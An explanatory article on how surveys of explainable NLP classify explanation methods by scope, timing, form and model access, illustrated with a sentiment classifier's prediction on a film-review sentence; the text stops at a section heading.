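# How surveys of explainable NLP classify explanation methods: local or global, post-hoc or self-explaining

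## What an explanation of a language model's prediction is

An explanation method produces a human-readable account of why a machine-learning model made a prediction, or of how the model works in general. In natural language processing (NLP), the need for such methods grew as neural networks replaced older techniques. *A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) notes that many older systems used rules, decision trees or logistic regression, which a person could follow directly. A deep network often predicts better but provides no readable record of how it reached its result. Research on this problem is called explainable AI, or XAI, and many authors use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably.

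Several surveys published between 2020 and 2022 classify NLP explanation methods mainly by whether an explanation concerns one prediction or the whole model, whether it is produced with the prediction or afterwards, and how much access to the model the method needs.

### One sentence under several methods

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021) use a small example throughout their survey, *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*. A neural classifier takes a sentence from a film review and outputs the probability that its sentiment is positive. For "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy", the probability is 0.91. Madsen and colleagues made up this figure and the accompanying explanations, so the example can show the kind of explanation each method produces, but not which method is right.

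Suppose first that the classifier were a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input in which each branch ends in a label. The tree might test whether the sentence contains "best" and, if so, whether it contains "not". *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) describes how to read the path from the first test to the label as an if-then rule. Here the rule would be "if the sentence contains 'best' and does not contain 'not', then positive", which is also what the program computed. A neural network has no such path. It turns each word into a list of numbers, combines the lists through many layers of arithmetic, and outputs 0.91.

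Many networks contain attention layers, which compute a weight for each word that determines how much the word's numbers contribute to the next layer. An attention-based explanation displays these weights, for example as a heat map that shades "best" and "unpredictable" darkest. The network computes the weights before it outputs the prediction.

Gradient scores take one more calculation. The method differentiates the probability with respect to the numbers that encode each word, and so measures how much the 0.91 would move under a very small change there. It then reduces the result to one score per word, usually by taking a norm:

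score(word) = ‖ ∂p(positive | sentence) / ∂word ‖

Taking the norm discards the sign, so a high score for "unpredictable" does not show whether the word pushed the prediction towards positive or away from it. In a linear model the gradient equals the model's weights, but in a neural network it gives only a first-order approximation of the model around this one sentence.

LIME, another widely used method, uses only the classifier's outputs. It makes variants of the sentence, for instance by masking "best" or "comedy", records the classifier's probability for each variant, and fits a logistic regression to the results. The regression is a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the original, in this case only for inputs near that one sentence. Its weights are the explanation. They can be positive or negative, and a penalty in the fitting drives some of them to zero, so "best" might get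 a large positive weight and "the" a weight of zero. Attention, gradients and LIME all give each word a number, called a word-importance score (or feature attribution, or saliency).

Other methods trace the prediction to the training data. Influence functions estimate how the model's error on the comedy sentence would change if a given training sentence were left out. The estimate combines the error gradients for the two sentences with the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for every sentence. In Madsen and colleagues' invented results, "a delightfully unpredictable, hilarious comedy" scores 3.82 and "loud and thoroughly obnoxious comedy" scores −1.51.

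A rationale is a part of the input text selected as the basis for a prediction. In one design, one component of the model selects a few words, such as "best and most unpredictable", and another classifies the text from those words alone. A free-text explanation is a new sentence, such as "The reviewer calls it the best comedy of the year." The classifier may write it, or a separate generator may write it after the prediction.

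A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's internal states to test whether some property can be recovered from them. It might show that the state for "unpredictable" is enough to identify the word as an adjective. This result would show what the network encodes, but it would not explain the 0.91.

Finally, some methods alter the sentence until the prediction flips. A counterfactual does this by changing the meaning. In the made-up results, changing the text to "the year's worst and least unpredictable comedy" lowers the probability to 0.11. An adversarial example keeps the meaning, and replacing "best" with "finest" is enough to lower the probability to 0.30.

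### Scope, timing and model access

An explanation's scope is local if it covers one input and its prediction, such as the classifier's prediction for the comedy sentence, and global if it covers the model's behaviour as a whole. For a global explanation, Guidotti and colleagues require that a person can follow the model's entire logic to all its possible outcomes. A model may therefore be understandable locally but not globally. *A Review of Taxonomies of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Methods* (Speith, 2022) gives the example of a very large decision tree, which is hard to comprehend as a whole although anyone could trace a single classification through it.

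Post-hoc and self-explaining methods differ in when they produce the explanation. Post-hoc methods, such as LIME, produce it in an extra step after prediction or training. Self-explaining models produce it while predicting, as when a classifier must select its rationale before it can classify. Other authors call self-explaining models "intrinsic", "built-in" or "ante-hoc".

Methods differ in how much access to the model they need. A black-box method needs only inputs and outputs, so it would work on the comedy classifier even through a web service that returned only 0.91. A white-box method needs gradients, weights or internal states. Many authors combine this distinction with the question of how general a method is, and call methods model-agnostic or model-specific. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, defines model-agnostic methods as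 those without access to internal structure, and model-specific methods as those that use it, for example through the weights of a linear model or the cut-offs in a decision tree. For neural networks, the questions of access and generality can have different answers. Gradient scores need access to the model's internals but work on almost any network, because almost all networks are differentiable.

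By these definitions the methods fall out as follows.

| Method | Scope | Timing | What it must see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, read directly | Local or global | Self-explaining | The tests in the tree |
| Attention weights | Local | Self-explaining | The attention layers |
| Gradient scores | Local | Post-hoc | Gradients |
| LIME | Local | Post-hoc | Inputs and outputs |
| Influence functions | Local | Post-hoc | Gradients and training data |
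| Selected rationale | Local | Self-explaining | A model built to select words |
| Free-text explanation | Local | Either | Depends on the design |
| Probe | Global | Post-hoc | Internal states |

Surveys differ on where influence functions belong in the table. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) lists them as global explanations of the model. Madsen and colleagues count them as local because the search for influential sentences starts from one input.

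### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be classified on all three axes and still be false. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the prediction, from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Earlier work had often conflated the two.

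Suppose a separate generator, trained on explanations by human writers, wrote the sentence "The reviewer calls it the best comedy of the year". The explanation will probably sound right, because the generator learned from people who gave good reasons. But the classifier may have output 0.91 because the word "comedy" occurred mostly in favourable reviews. Jacovi and Goldberg cite this design as one where plausibility dominates and nothing guarantees faithfulness. They consider a plausible but possibly unfaithful explanation dangerous when somebody acts on it, such as a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning.

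An explanation can also be faithful but unconvincing. Guidotti and colleagues describe a classifier for wolves and huskies that identified wolves solely by the snow in the background. A heat map highlighting the snow would explain that classifier faithfully, but a viewer who expected to see ears and a muzzle highlighted might conclude that the explanation method was broken. Madsen and colleagues mention the extreme case of printing all of a model's weights, a complete explanation that would convince nobody.

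For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness, including tests of whether explanations help people at a task. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the more sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though none of the highlights reflected the classifier's reasoning.

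Guidotti and colleagues use the term fidelity for how closely a surrogate model's outputs match those of the black box it imitates. They compute it like accuracy, but with the black box's outputs in place of the correct answers. If a surrogate agrees with the comedy classifier on 95 sentences out of 100, its fidelity is 95%. Danilevsky and colleagues caution that a surrogate and the original model may reach the same results by completely different mechanisms.

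### Where the axes came from

The axes are older than the NLP surveys and were first set out in general surveys that covered much more than text. Guidotti and colleagues were writing about opaque decision systems of every sort, including credit scoring and criminal risk scores, a few months before the European Union's data-protection regulation took effect with its much-debated right to an explanation. They sorted the literature first by the problem a researcher wants to solve, and found four: building a readable model that imitates the black box everywhere, finding the reasons behind a single outcome, showing how outputs respond to inputs, and designing a transparent model from the start instead of using a black box. The first two problems differ in scope and the last differs from the others in timing, but Guidotti and colleagues did not yet treat scope and timing as independent axes. They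 then subdivided the literature by the kind of explaining device, black box and data.

Adadi and Berrada (2018) wrote *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* for a different reader, the researcher who needs an entry point to a fast-growing field. They objected that the earlier survey's technical detail made it hard to get a quick overview. Their own survey draws on 381 papers and classifies explanation strategies by the three distinctions in nearly their present form: built-in or post-hoc, global or local, and model-specific or model-agnostic.

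A year later, Arya, Bellamy and colleagues (2019), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, turned the distinctions into questions for the person who wants an explanation. Their taxonomy, which accompanied an IBM software toolkit, is a small decision tree. Its questions include whether the user wants to understand the data or the model, and whether they want an explanation of one prediction or of the whole model. They illustrate it with three people at a bank. A loan officer who wants to check a recommendation gets a local, post-hoc explanation by example, in the form of similar past applicants. A rejected applicant also gets a local, post-hoc explanation, but one based on the features of his own profile, so that he can see what to change. An executive who wants assurance about the system in general gets a global explanation in the form of a surrogate model.

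Arya and colleagues also distinguished directly interpretable models from self-explaining ones. A directly interpretable model, such as a small decision tree, is one that most users can understand as it stands. A self-explaining model generates explanations of its individual predictions but may otherwise be opaque.

Danilevsky and colleagues, also at IBM, applied this classification to NLP in what was, to their knowledge, the first survey of explainable AI in the field. They credit the distinctions of scope and timing to the two 2018 surveys and adapt some of their terms from Arya and colleagues. They also noticed that Guidotti and colleagues' separation of the explaining device from the black box it explains suits surrogate models but not most of the recent NLP work, in which the same network could produce both the prediction and the explanation.

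### What a classification is for

If the vendor of the comedy classifier provides only probabilities, a user cannot compute gradient scores but can use LIME instead, since both return a number for each word. A probe cannot replace either, because it describes something different. If the classifier is already in use, switching to a design that selects its own rationale would require building a new model. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) states that the toolkit's taxonomy was meant to help people of varied backgrounds choose a method for their application.

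These distinctions remain in use. Speith found all three across eleven papers on XAI taxonomies from 2019 to 2021. *Transparent AI* (2025) presents them to practitioners as a guide to choosing tools, and *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (2026) lists them, using "pre-hoc" for explanations that designers build in before or during training.

Even methods in the same cell of the table can't always replace each other. LIME and gradient scores are both local and post-hoc, but only LIME's scores show which words raised the 0.91 and which lowered it. Speith adds that authors often present their categories as mutually exclusive when a method could belong to several.

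Users also infer guarantees from a method's category, but only some of these follow from the definitions. Madsen and colleagues point out that a post-hoc method cannot harm a model's performance, which holds if the model is already finished and the method leaves it unchanged. Other guarantees are empirical claims that need evidence. *Transparent AI* describes model-specific techniques as generally more precise, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that models designed for interpretability give more faithful explanations than post-hoc methods do. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it, and they want such models to face the same tests of faithfulness as other models and methods.

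## Sorting by scope and timing

Danilevsky and colleagues wrote their survey for developers, but they had in mind explanations for end users who want to understand how a model arrived at its result. Guidotti and colleagues had called this the outcome explanation problem. Such explanations might help users trust a system's predictions and give feedback that developers could use to improve the system.

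The IBM group searched the proceedings of four major NLP conferences (ACL, NAACL, EMNLP and COLING) from 2013 to 2019 for titles containing words such as "explainability", "interpretability" or "transparent". They reasoned that authors who consider explainability a major part of their work are likely to mention it in the title. They found 107 papers and kept the 50 that treated explainability as a way to understand how a model arrives at its result.

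At least two reviewers analysed each paper individually and consulted others when they disagreed. The survey doesn't report how often they disagreed. To keep the presentation simple, it classifies each paper only by its main category for each aspect, even if the paper fits several. For example, a question-answering paper by Sydorova, Poerner and Roth presents both self-explaining and post-hoc techniques but is classified only as self-explaining.

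### The four cells

The scheme asks about the scope and the timing of each explanation, and the two answers give four cells.

| Cell | Where the explanation comes from | Papers | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local self-explaining | Information the model makes available while making one prediction | 35 | Feature importance 22, induction 6, provenance 3, surrogate 3, example-driven 1 |
| Local post-hoc | Additional operations after one prediction | 11 | Feature importance 5, surrogate 4, example-driven 2 |
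| Global post-hoc | Additional operations that explain the entire model's reasoning | 3 | Feature importance 2, surrogate 1 |
| Global self-explaining | The predictive model itself | 1 | Induction 1 |

Danilevsky and colleagues cite attention as an example of a local self-explaining method and LIME as an example of a local post-hoc one. Their examples of global self-explaining models are decision trees and rule-based systems. The only paper they list in that category, by Pröllochs, Feuerriegel and Neumann, describes a narrower system that uses reinforcement learning to learn readable rules for negation.

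Danilevsky and colleagues also merge two categories that Arya and colleagues had kept separate, treating "directly interpretable" as another name for "self-explaining". Under this scheme, a small decision tree and a deep network with an attention layer are both self-explaining and differ only in scope.

### Techniques, operations and displays

The survey presents the four cells as a convenient high-level classification that leaves out other important characteristics. It adds two aspects: how a method derives an explanation and how the system presents it to the user. Danilevsky and colleagues separate these because AI scientists and engineers produce a "raw explanation", such as a list of attention scores, while user interface designers should ideally decide how to show it.

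They found five techniques for deriving explanations. Feature importance, the most common, scores words, or sometimes features designed by hand or learned by the network. Another technique uses surrogate models. Example-driven methods show the user similar cases, usually from labelled data. Provenance-based methods show some or all of the steps that led to the answer, which suits question answering, where a system may reach an answer through a series of lookups. Declarative induction produces rules, trees or programs that a person can read.

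A single system can use more than one technique. The question-answering system QUINT, for example, shows the query template that best matches the user's question (an example-driven explanation) and the entities it took from its knowledge base (provenance).

The techniques rely on computations that the survey calls operations. These include gradients, attention and LIME's random changes to the input. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another operation, starts from the output and distributes relevance backwards through the network, layer by layer. Researchers can also use the gates inside a recurrent network, which control what it carries forward from word to word, or design an architecture that imitates the steps a person would take. The same operation can appear in more than one category, as gradients do in both local post-hoc and local self-explaining methods.

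The displays are heat maps, raw rules or programs, sentences and raw examples. Every paper that used feature importance also used a heat map or similar highlighting. Users must be able to read raw logical rules to understand them, and Danilevsky and colleagues note that such displays may implicitly be aimed at more advanced users.

Across all four cells, 29 of the 50 papers relied on feature importance and 8 on surrogate models. Few papers tested their explanations carefully. Thirty-two had either no standardised evaluation or only an informal one, typically a discussion of how well a few examples matched human intuition. Twelve compared their explanations with reference explanations, and nine asked people to judge them. These figures add up to more than 50 because some papers did both. The number of judges ranged from 1 to 25.

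An informal check against intuition measures plausibility at best. Comparing explanations with references written by people can have the same limitation, since the model may have used other evidence. Many papers did not state which quality they were evaluating. The counts therefore describe what researchers built and how they classified it, but are not evidence that methods in the larger cells explain models better. Danilevsky and colleagues called on researchers to ask whether a claimed explanation faithfully explains the prediction.

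They also noticed that many explanations cover only part of the path from input to output. They give the example of two systems that solve mathematical word problems. One, by Amini and colleagues, shows the sequence of operations that gives the answer but not how it derived those operations from the text. An advanced user might be satisfied with the operations alone. An earlier system, by Ling and colleagues, adds sentences describing the reasoning behind the formulas. Both systems explain a single prediction, so classifying them by scope does not capture this difference.

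### Why the global cells are nearly empty

Only four papers offered global explanations, and Danilevsky and colleagues gave two reasons. First, they looked for explanations that justify predictions and left out work that helps people understand a model's behaviour in general, such as most probes. Second, research under the name of explainable AI concentrates on opaque models. Rule-based models and decision trees are already clear as a whole, so researchers seldom describe them as explainable. Danilevsky and colleagues thought this might be an oversight, because transparent models would be a good place to test ways of evaluating explanations.

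For both reasons, the count of four papers is a poor estimate of how much global work existed. The title search probably lowered the count further, since it would miss a paper that presented a rule-based system without calling it "interpretable".

A later and much larger count supports the first reason. Calderon and Reichart (2024), in *On Behalf of the Stakeholders*, retrieved 14,676 papers and used a language model to select and label 2,009 relevant ones. They included any method that gives insight into a mechanism of an NLP system. Their global categories therefore included probes, test sets designed to reveal particular weaknesses, and mechanistic interpretability, the study of what internal components such as neurons and attention heads do. Within NLP, 57.3% of the papers were local and 42.7% global, compared with 92% and 8% in the IBM survey. The two surveys also covered different years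 and used different search methods, but the most obvious source of such a large gap is what each counted as an explanation.

### Two variants from 2021

Luo, Ivison and colleagues (2021) cover only local methods in *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing*. They adopt Guidotti and colleagues' strict definition of global interpretability, and argue that meeting it often requires a special kind of model or major changes to an existing one. They chose local methods because these apply more widely and because they wanted to support users without expertise in machine learning.

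One survey divides methods by timing into "post-hoc", applied to an existing model, and "in-built", integrated into the model. In-built explanations may come from a transparent model, such as a decision tree, or from an opaque process, such as a network generating a sentence about its prediction. For its main divisions, the survey instead sorts local methods into feature importance, natural language explanations and probing. Probing counts as local there because the survey describes it as an examination of internal states for given inputs.

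Luo and colleagues also treat faithfulness as a separate dimension, alongside stability (similar inputs should receive similar explanations), comprehensibility and trustworthiness. They note that people used to worry about faithfulness mainly for post-hoc methods such as LIME, but later work also raised doubts about built-in explanations from attention weights.

*Interpreting Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2021) sorts methods by where the evidence for an explanation comes from, instead of by scope. Training-focused methods identify the training examples responsible for a prediction, while test-focused methods identify the responsible parts of the new input. For the comedy sentence from the film review, a training-focused method might return an old review of another comedy, and a test-focused method might highlight "best". A hybrid method first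 identifies "best" as important and then finds the training examples that made it important. All of these methods explain a prediction on a particular input, so this classification drops the global row, which was nearly empty.

The influence functions described earlier are one of their training-focused methods. For a training sentence *z* and a new sentence *x*, the score is

influence(*z*, *x*) = ∇L(*x*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(*z*)

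Here L is the model's error on a sentence, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the error over the training set. If the score is positive, removing *z* is expected to lower the model's confidence about *x*. Computing the inverse of H for a large network takes a lot of computation, and so does searching through all the training sentences. Sun and colleagues describe one improvement that searches only the sentences nearest to *x*, speeds up the calculation with the inverse, and runs it on several processors, for an 80-fold speedup.

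Another training-focused method needs less computation because it skips this estimate. It stores the trained network's internal representation of every training sentence and retrieves the sentences whose representations are closest to that of the new sentence. The proportion of these neighbours that share the predicted label indicates how far the training data support the prediction. If the network predicts that a review is positive, and nine of the ten nearest reviews are labelled positive, the proportion is 90%.

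For timing, Sun and colleagues distinguish "joint" from "post-hoc" approaches. In a joint approach, the explaining part is built into the main model and trained with it, as with attention. A post-hoc approach begins after the main model has finished training. The earlier IBM survey used "post-hoc" for operations that follow a prediction. LIME is post-hoc under both definitions because it needs a trained model and a prediction to explain. The difference matters more for methods that modify a finished model before it predicts anything.

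### What the two questions can separate

The IBM scheme has the advantage of being simple. A developer who cannot retrain a classifier can rule out the methods labeled self-explaining without knowing how they compute their results. The distinctions between local and global and between post-hoc and self-explaining also apply to translation and question answering, and to decision trees as well as neural networks.

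Different users also need explanations of different scope. Calderon and Reichart note that a physician wants to understand the prediction for one patient, while a scientist usually wants a broader pattern. In their count, 66.5% of the papers from healthcare fields used local explanations, and 75% of those from neuroscience used global ones. But they warn that researchers outside NLP often choose LIME or a related method called SHAP because convenient software is available.

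People can also apply the scope label fairly consistently. One of the two authors checked the language model's work by labelling 100 papers by hand, and more than 90% of the model's labels were correct for each property, including scope. The labelling is better documented than in the IBM survey, although only one person checked it.

The weakness of sorting by scope and timing is that most papers fall into the same category. Of the 50 papers, 35 (70%) are local and self-explaining. Two different papers picked at random from the survey have a 53% chance of sharing one of the four categories, compared with a 38% chance of sharing one of the five techniques. Scope adds little to the classification because 46 papers are local and only 4 are global, while timing divides them into 36 self-explaining and 14 post-hoc.

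The large cell also mixes explanations that a user would hardly regard as alternatives, such as a heat map of attention weights, a program that solves an algebra problem, and a sentence filled in from a template. A developer who learns only that a method is local and self-explaining does not know what the user will see. Danilevsky and colleagues supply that information through the other aspects of their classification. Even grouping papers by both cell and technique leaves 22 in the largest group.

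### The axes in surveys of large language models

Surveys after 2022 had to deal with large language models (LLMs), which people can direct to new tasks through written instructions. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore sorts explanation methods first by whether developers fine-tune the model, training it further on labelled examples of a single task, or users prompt it without further training. It sorts them second by whether the explanations are local or global. Timing appears only in the discussion of free-text explanations, which a system may write before, after or together with its prediction.

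This survey covers many global methods, including probes, concept-based methods and studies of single neurons. In one project that Zhao and colleagues describe, OpenAI used GPT-4 to write a short description of what activates a given neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activity on new text from the description alone, and OpenAI scored the description by how closely the predicted activity matched the real activity. More than 1,000 neurons received high-scoring descriptions. Such a description applies across many inputs, but it explains only one small component, not the model's whole predictive process.

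Other authors go further and nearly equate global explanation with the study of internal mechanisms. *From Understanding to Utilization* (2024) places probing and mechanistic interpretability together under global analysis. Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of Large Language Models*, divide the subject into local explainability and mechanistic interpretability, and treat "global" and "mechanistic" as names for the same thing. They also give both sides a formal definition. A local explanation of a model *f* at input *x* is a simpler function *g* that minimises

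L(*f*, *g*; N) + λ · Ω(*g*)

The first term measures how badly *g* imitates *f* for inputs in a neighbourhood N around *x*, and Ω penalises complexity. This is essentially LIME's objective. A mechanistic explanation instead looks for internal functions φ₁ to φₖ, and a way F of combining them, such that

*f*(*x*) ≈ F(φ₁(*x*), …, φₖ(*x*))

The local formula describes a function that imitates the model near one input. This is narrower than the category it is meant to define, because Atakishiyev and colleagues also count free-text explanations and chains of thought (the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before answering) as local.

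*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) avoids equating the two terms by naming three levels: local, global and mechanistic. Calderon and Reichart had earlier dealt with the variety of global work by keeping scope and timing and adding what the method explains, what access it needs, how it presents its results and whether it uses causal reasoning. For example, a probe and a test set of difficult sentences are both global, but the probe relates inputs to internal states and the test set relates inputs to outputs.

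Generated text also makes it less obvious what a local explanation should cover. A sentiment classifier makes one prediction per review, while a language model makes one for each token (a word or word fragment) in its answer. *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) repeats both axes of the IBM survey almost unchanged and adds a distinction between model-agnostic and model-aware methods. The explanations it discusses are scores showing how each input token contributed to the next generated token.

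They point out that some next tokens are hardly worth explaining, such as a function word with little connection to what came before. Explanations can also depend on chance, because a model usually samples its next token from a probability distribution. A different random seed can produce another token and with it a completely different explanation. One remedy they suggest is to explain the distribution over likely tokens instead of the sampled token. The explanation would still be local, but it would no longer concern a single output.

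Authors also kept the terms for timing but defined them differently. Calderon and Reichart call an explanation intrinsic only if the model generates it during prediction and relies on it. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) classifies methods by stage of development, with "ante-hoc" methods during training and development and "post-hoc" ones after training. Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, use a causal test. They count a method as intrinsic if its interpretable components lie on the computation path, so that modifying them directly changes the model's output.

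| Survey | Scope | What makes an explanation self-explaining, joint or intrinsic |
|---|---|---|
| Danilevsky and colleagues | Local and global | It arises as part of the prediction |
| Luo and colleagues | Local only | It is integrated into the model |
| Sun and colleagues | No such division | The explaining part trains with the main model |
| Calderon and Reichart | Local and global | It arises during prediction and the model relies on it |
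| *Tracing the Data Trail* | Local and global | Its method belongs to training or development |
| Gao and colleagues | No such division | Its interpretable components lie on the computation path |

As a result, surveys can classify the same method differently. Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018) explained text classifiers through nearest neighbours in the training data. Danilevsky and colleagues list this paper as local post-hoc, and Sun and colleagues call nearest-neighbour interpretation post-hoc because it starts from a fully trained network. Calderon and Reichart put the paper among self-explaining models. They describe the neighbours as replacing the network's final layer at prediction time, so the examples shown to the user also determine the label. Both classifications are reasonable, since the method is applied after training but before the prediction.

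Such shifts make it risky to compare category sizes across surveys. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) states that most techniques used for LLMs are post-hoc, whereas 36 of the 50 papers in the IBM survey were self-explaining. Calderon and Reichart give no overall share for timing but assign a timing to each family of methods. The families they call intrinsic add up to 19% of the NLP papers from 2023 and 2024 that did not use an LLM, and 36% of those that did. Free-text explanations account for most of the second figure. An important difference from the IBM survey is that Calderon and Reichart count attention as a post-hoc method.

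Surveys also disagree about how to classify free-text explanations. *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025) calls chain-of-thought reasoning intrinsic, while *Triadic Fusion of Cognitive, Functional, and Causal Dimensions for Explainable LLMs* (2025) lists justifications obtained by prompting as post-hoc. *Triadic Fusion* also treats scope and timing as separate questions, whereas *LLMs for Explainable AI* divides only post-hoc explanations into local and global ones, so it has no category for a transparent model that a person can understand as a whole.

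A concept bottleneck model for film reviews can illustrate the causal test of Gao and colleagues. The model might first score a sentence on concepts such as "praises the humour" and then predict its sentiment from those scores alone, so changing a score could change the prediction. Editing the weights in LIME's surrogate, however, would leave the classifier's output at 0.91.

The test becomes harder to interpret when some information goes around the concepts. Hybrid bottleneck models add a side channel to recover accuracy lost in the bottleneck, so that the prediction depends on the concept scores *c* and on further, unlabelled information *z*:

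*y* = *f*(*c*, *z*)

Changing a concept score can still alter the output, and Gao and colleagues classify these models as intrinsic. They acknowledge that the explanation in such designs corresponds only partly to the computation. The concept scores could be causes of the prediction and still omit most of what determined it.

Gao and colleagues then divide intrinsic methods by design principle. Some models use operations with a clear mathematical meaning, and others align internal quantities with human concepts. Designers can also keep different factors in separate parts of the internal representation, route each input through selected modules, or train the network so that only a few of its pathways are active at once. Because these principles overlap, Gao and colleagues classify each method by the mechanism that most directly makes it interpretable.

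## Sorting by form of explanation and model access

An explanation's scope and timing do not determine its form. Madsen and colleagues made form the main division of their survey, released in 2021 and published in 2022. They start from an argument in the social sciences that an effective explanation selects one or two causes out of a possibly infinite number. Because methods select different things, the survey sorts them first by what they communicate and then by the information they use to produce the explanation.

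### Rows and columns

Madsen and colleagues survey post-hoc methods for neural networks and arrange them in a table. The rows are forms of explanation, ordered roughly from least to most abstract. The columns are the kinds of information a method uses, ordered roughly from least to most. A black-box method only runs the model. The dataset column adds all the training and validation examples, and further columns add gradients and the embedding matrix, which holds the list of numbers that represents each word in the vocabulary. A white-box method may use every weight and operation, as long as it does not depend on one particular architecture. Architecture-specific methods such as attention are in a separate column for self-explaining models, which includes only a few for comparison.

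| Form of explanation | Level | Example | Information the example uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input features | Local | Kernel SHAP | Outputs |
| Adversarial examples | Local | HotFlip | Gradients |
| Influential examples | Local | Influence functions | Gradients and training data |
| Counterfactuals | Local | Polyjuice | Outputs, a second model and an extra dataset |
| Natural language | Local | CAGE | Outputs, a second model and an extra dataset |
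| Concepts | Class | Natural indirect effect | Internal states and an extra dataset |
| Vocabulary | Global | Rotation of embeddings | Embedding matrix |
| Ensemble | Global | SP-LIME | Outputs and the dataset |
| Linguistic information | Global | Structural probes | Embeddings or internal states, and an extra dataset |
| Rules | Global | SEAR | Outputs and a second model |

Most rows contain several methods that need different levels of access to the model. The row for input features covers word-importance scores. Kernel SHAP computes these from the model's outputs alone, by including and leaving out words in different combinations, while gradient-based methods need access to the model's gradients. Someone who has decided to show users a heat map can look along this row for a method that fits the available access.

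LIME needs no gradients or weights, but it is in the dataset column because Madsen and colleagues count the dataset among its inputs. The version that masks words in the input sentence seems to need only the model's outputs, so LIME's column depends on the version.

The columns show only how much access a method needs to the model it explains. Several methods near the black-box end also need a second large model, and the survey marks this requirement with a small symbol. These methods are easy to apply to a closed system, but part of their explanations may come from the second model.

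### Four methods on the comedy sentence

HotFlip looks for a word swap that raises the classifier's error while keeping the meaning. Trying every swap would take one run of the classifier each. With the eight tokens of "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that would be about 80,000 runs. HotFlip instead estimates the effect of every swap from a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients:

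change in error ≈ ∂L/∂x(*t*, new word) − ∂L/∂x(*t*, old word)

Here L is the error, and x(*t*, *w*) is the input entry that records whether word *w* stands at position *t*. HotFlip considers only words whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the original word, and chooses the swap with the highest estimate. In an invented example from Madsen and colleagues, it first replaces "best" with "finest". It then replaces "unpredictable" with "unforeseeable", which lowers the probability of a positive label from 0.30 to 0.08. HotFlip therefore belongs in the row for adversarial examples and the column for gradients.

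Semantically Equivalent Adversaries (SEA) is in the same row but needs only the classifier's outputs. A separate paraphrasing model rewords the sentence, and SEA scores each rewording *x̃* by how likely that model finds it:

S(*x*, *x̃*) = min(1, *q*(*x̃* | *x*) / *q*(*x* | *x*))

The division corrects for length, since long sentences are less likely than short ones. SEA keeps a rewording if it scores at least 0.8 and changes the predicted label. "The best and most unpredictable comedy this year" scores 0.87 and lowers the probability to 0.13. SEA can move and delete several words at once, whereas HotFlip's greedy search would miss combined effects such as a double negative, but SEA needs a paraphrasing model that takes a lot of compute.

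An extension called SEAR collects the word changes that SEA finds and keeps those that often succeed. For example, one invented rule replaces "the year's" with "this year" and flips 1% of predictions. SEAR thus builds a global explanation from the results of SEA's local search, and this global explanation has its own row.

CAGE explains a prediction in a sentence. It uses a language model trained on crowd workers' explanations to write similar ones, given a question and an answer. For the comedy sentence and the label "positive", it might write "unpredictable comedies are funny". CAGE needs only the predicted label from the classifier, so it belongs in the black-box column.

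The last example, SP-LIME, gives an overview of the model through a small selection of local explanations. It runs LIME on every sentence in the dataset and adds up each word's absolute weights to find which words matter most overall. It then selects a fixed number of sentences that together cover as many important words as possible. If the comedy sentence already covers "best", a second sentence containing "best" adds no coverage for that word. In an experiment by the method's developers, people picked the better of two classifiers, one trained on biased data. With SP-LIME's selection, 89% chose correctly, compared with 75% when they saw explanations of randomly chosen sentences.

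### Explaining one class

Madsen and colleagues add the class explanation, a third level of scope between local and global that summarises the model for one output class. For the film-review classifier, it might describe how a concept such as genre affects the label "positive" across all reviews. They argue that a local explanation offers only anecdotal evidence, while a global one can be too abstract to connect to anything definite. A class explanation covers many inputs but still concerns an outcome the user can name.

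Their one example comes from Vig and colleagues, who studied gender bias in a small version of the language model GPT-2. Given the prompt "The nurse said that", they compared the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word:

bias(*x*) = *p*(he | *x*) / *p*(she | *x*)

To find out which parts of the network carry the stereotype, they replaced "nurse" with "man" and recorded the output of one attention head. They then ran the original prompt again with that head's output fixed at the recorded value. The head's natural indirect effect is the average relative change in the ratio over many prompts:

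NIE = average of [bias(*x*, with the head's value replaced) / bias(*x*) − 1]

If replacing one head's value raised the ratio from 0.25 to 0.50, the effect for that prompt would be 1. A head with no influence would score 0. This result comes from intervening in the network, unlike a correlation between attention and gender. Vig and colleagues did not test whether the resulting explanation was faithful or useful to people, and Madsen and colleagues say it is not obvious how anyone could test its faithfulness.

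This level is therefore supported more by argument than by results. The survey lists only one method for class explanations. Work on concepts was much more common in computer vision, for example on whether a network recognises zebras by their stripes or by the savannah behind them. Concept explanations require labelled examples of each concept, which are laborious and awkward to collect when the user has no particular concept in mind.

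### Does abstraction cost faithfulness?

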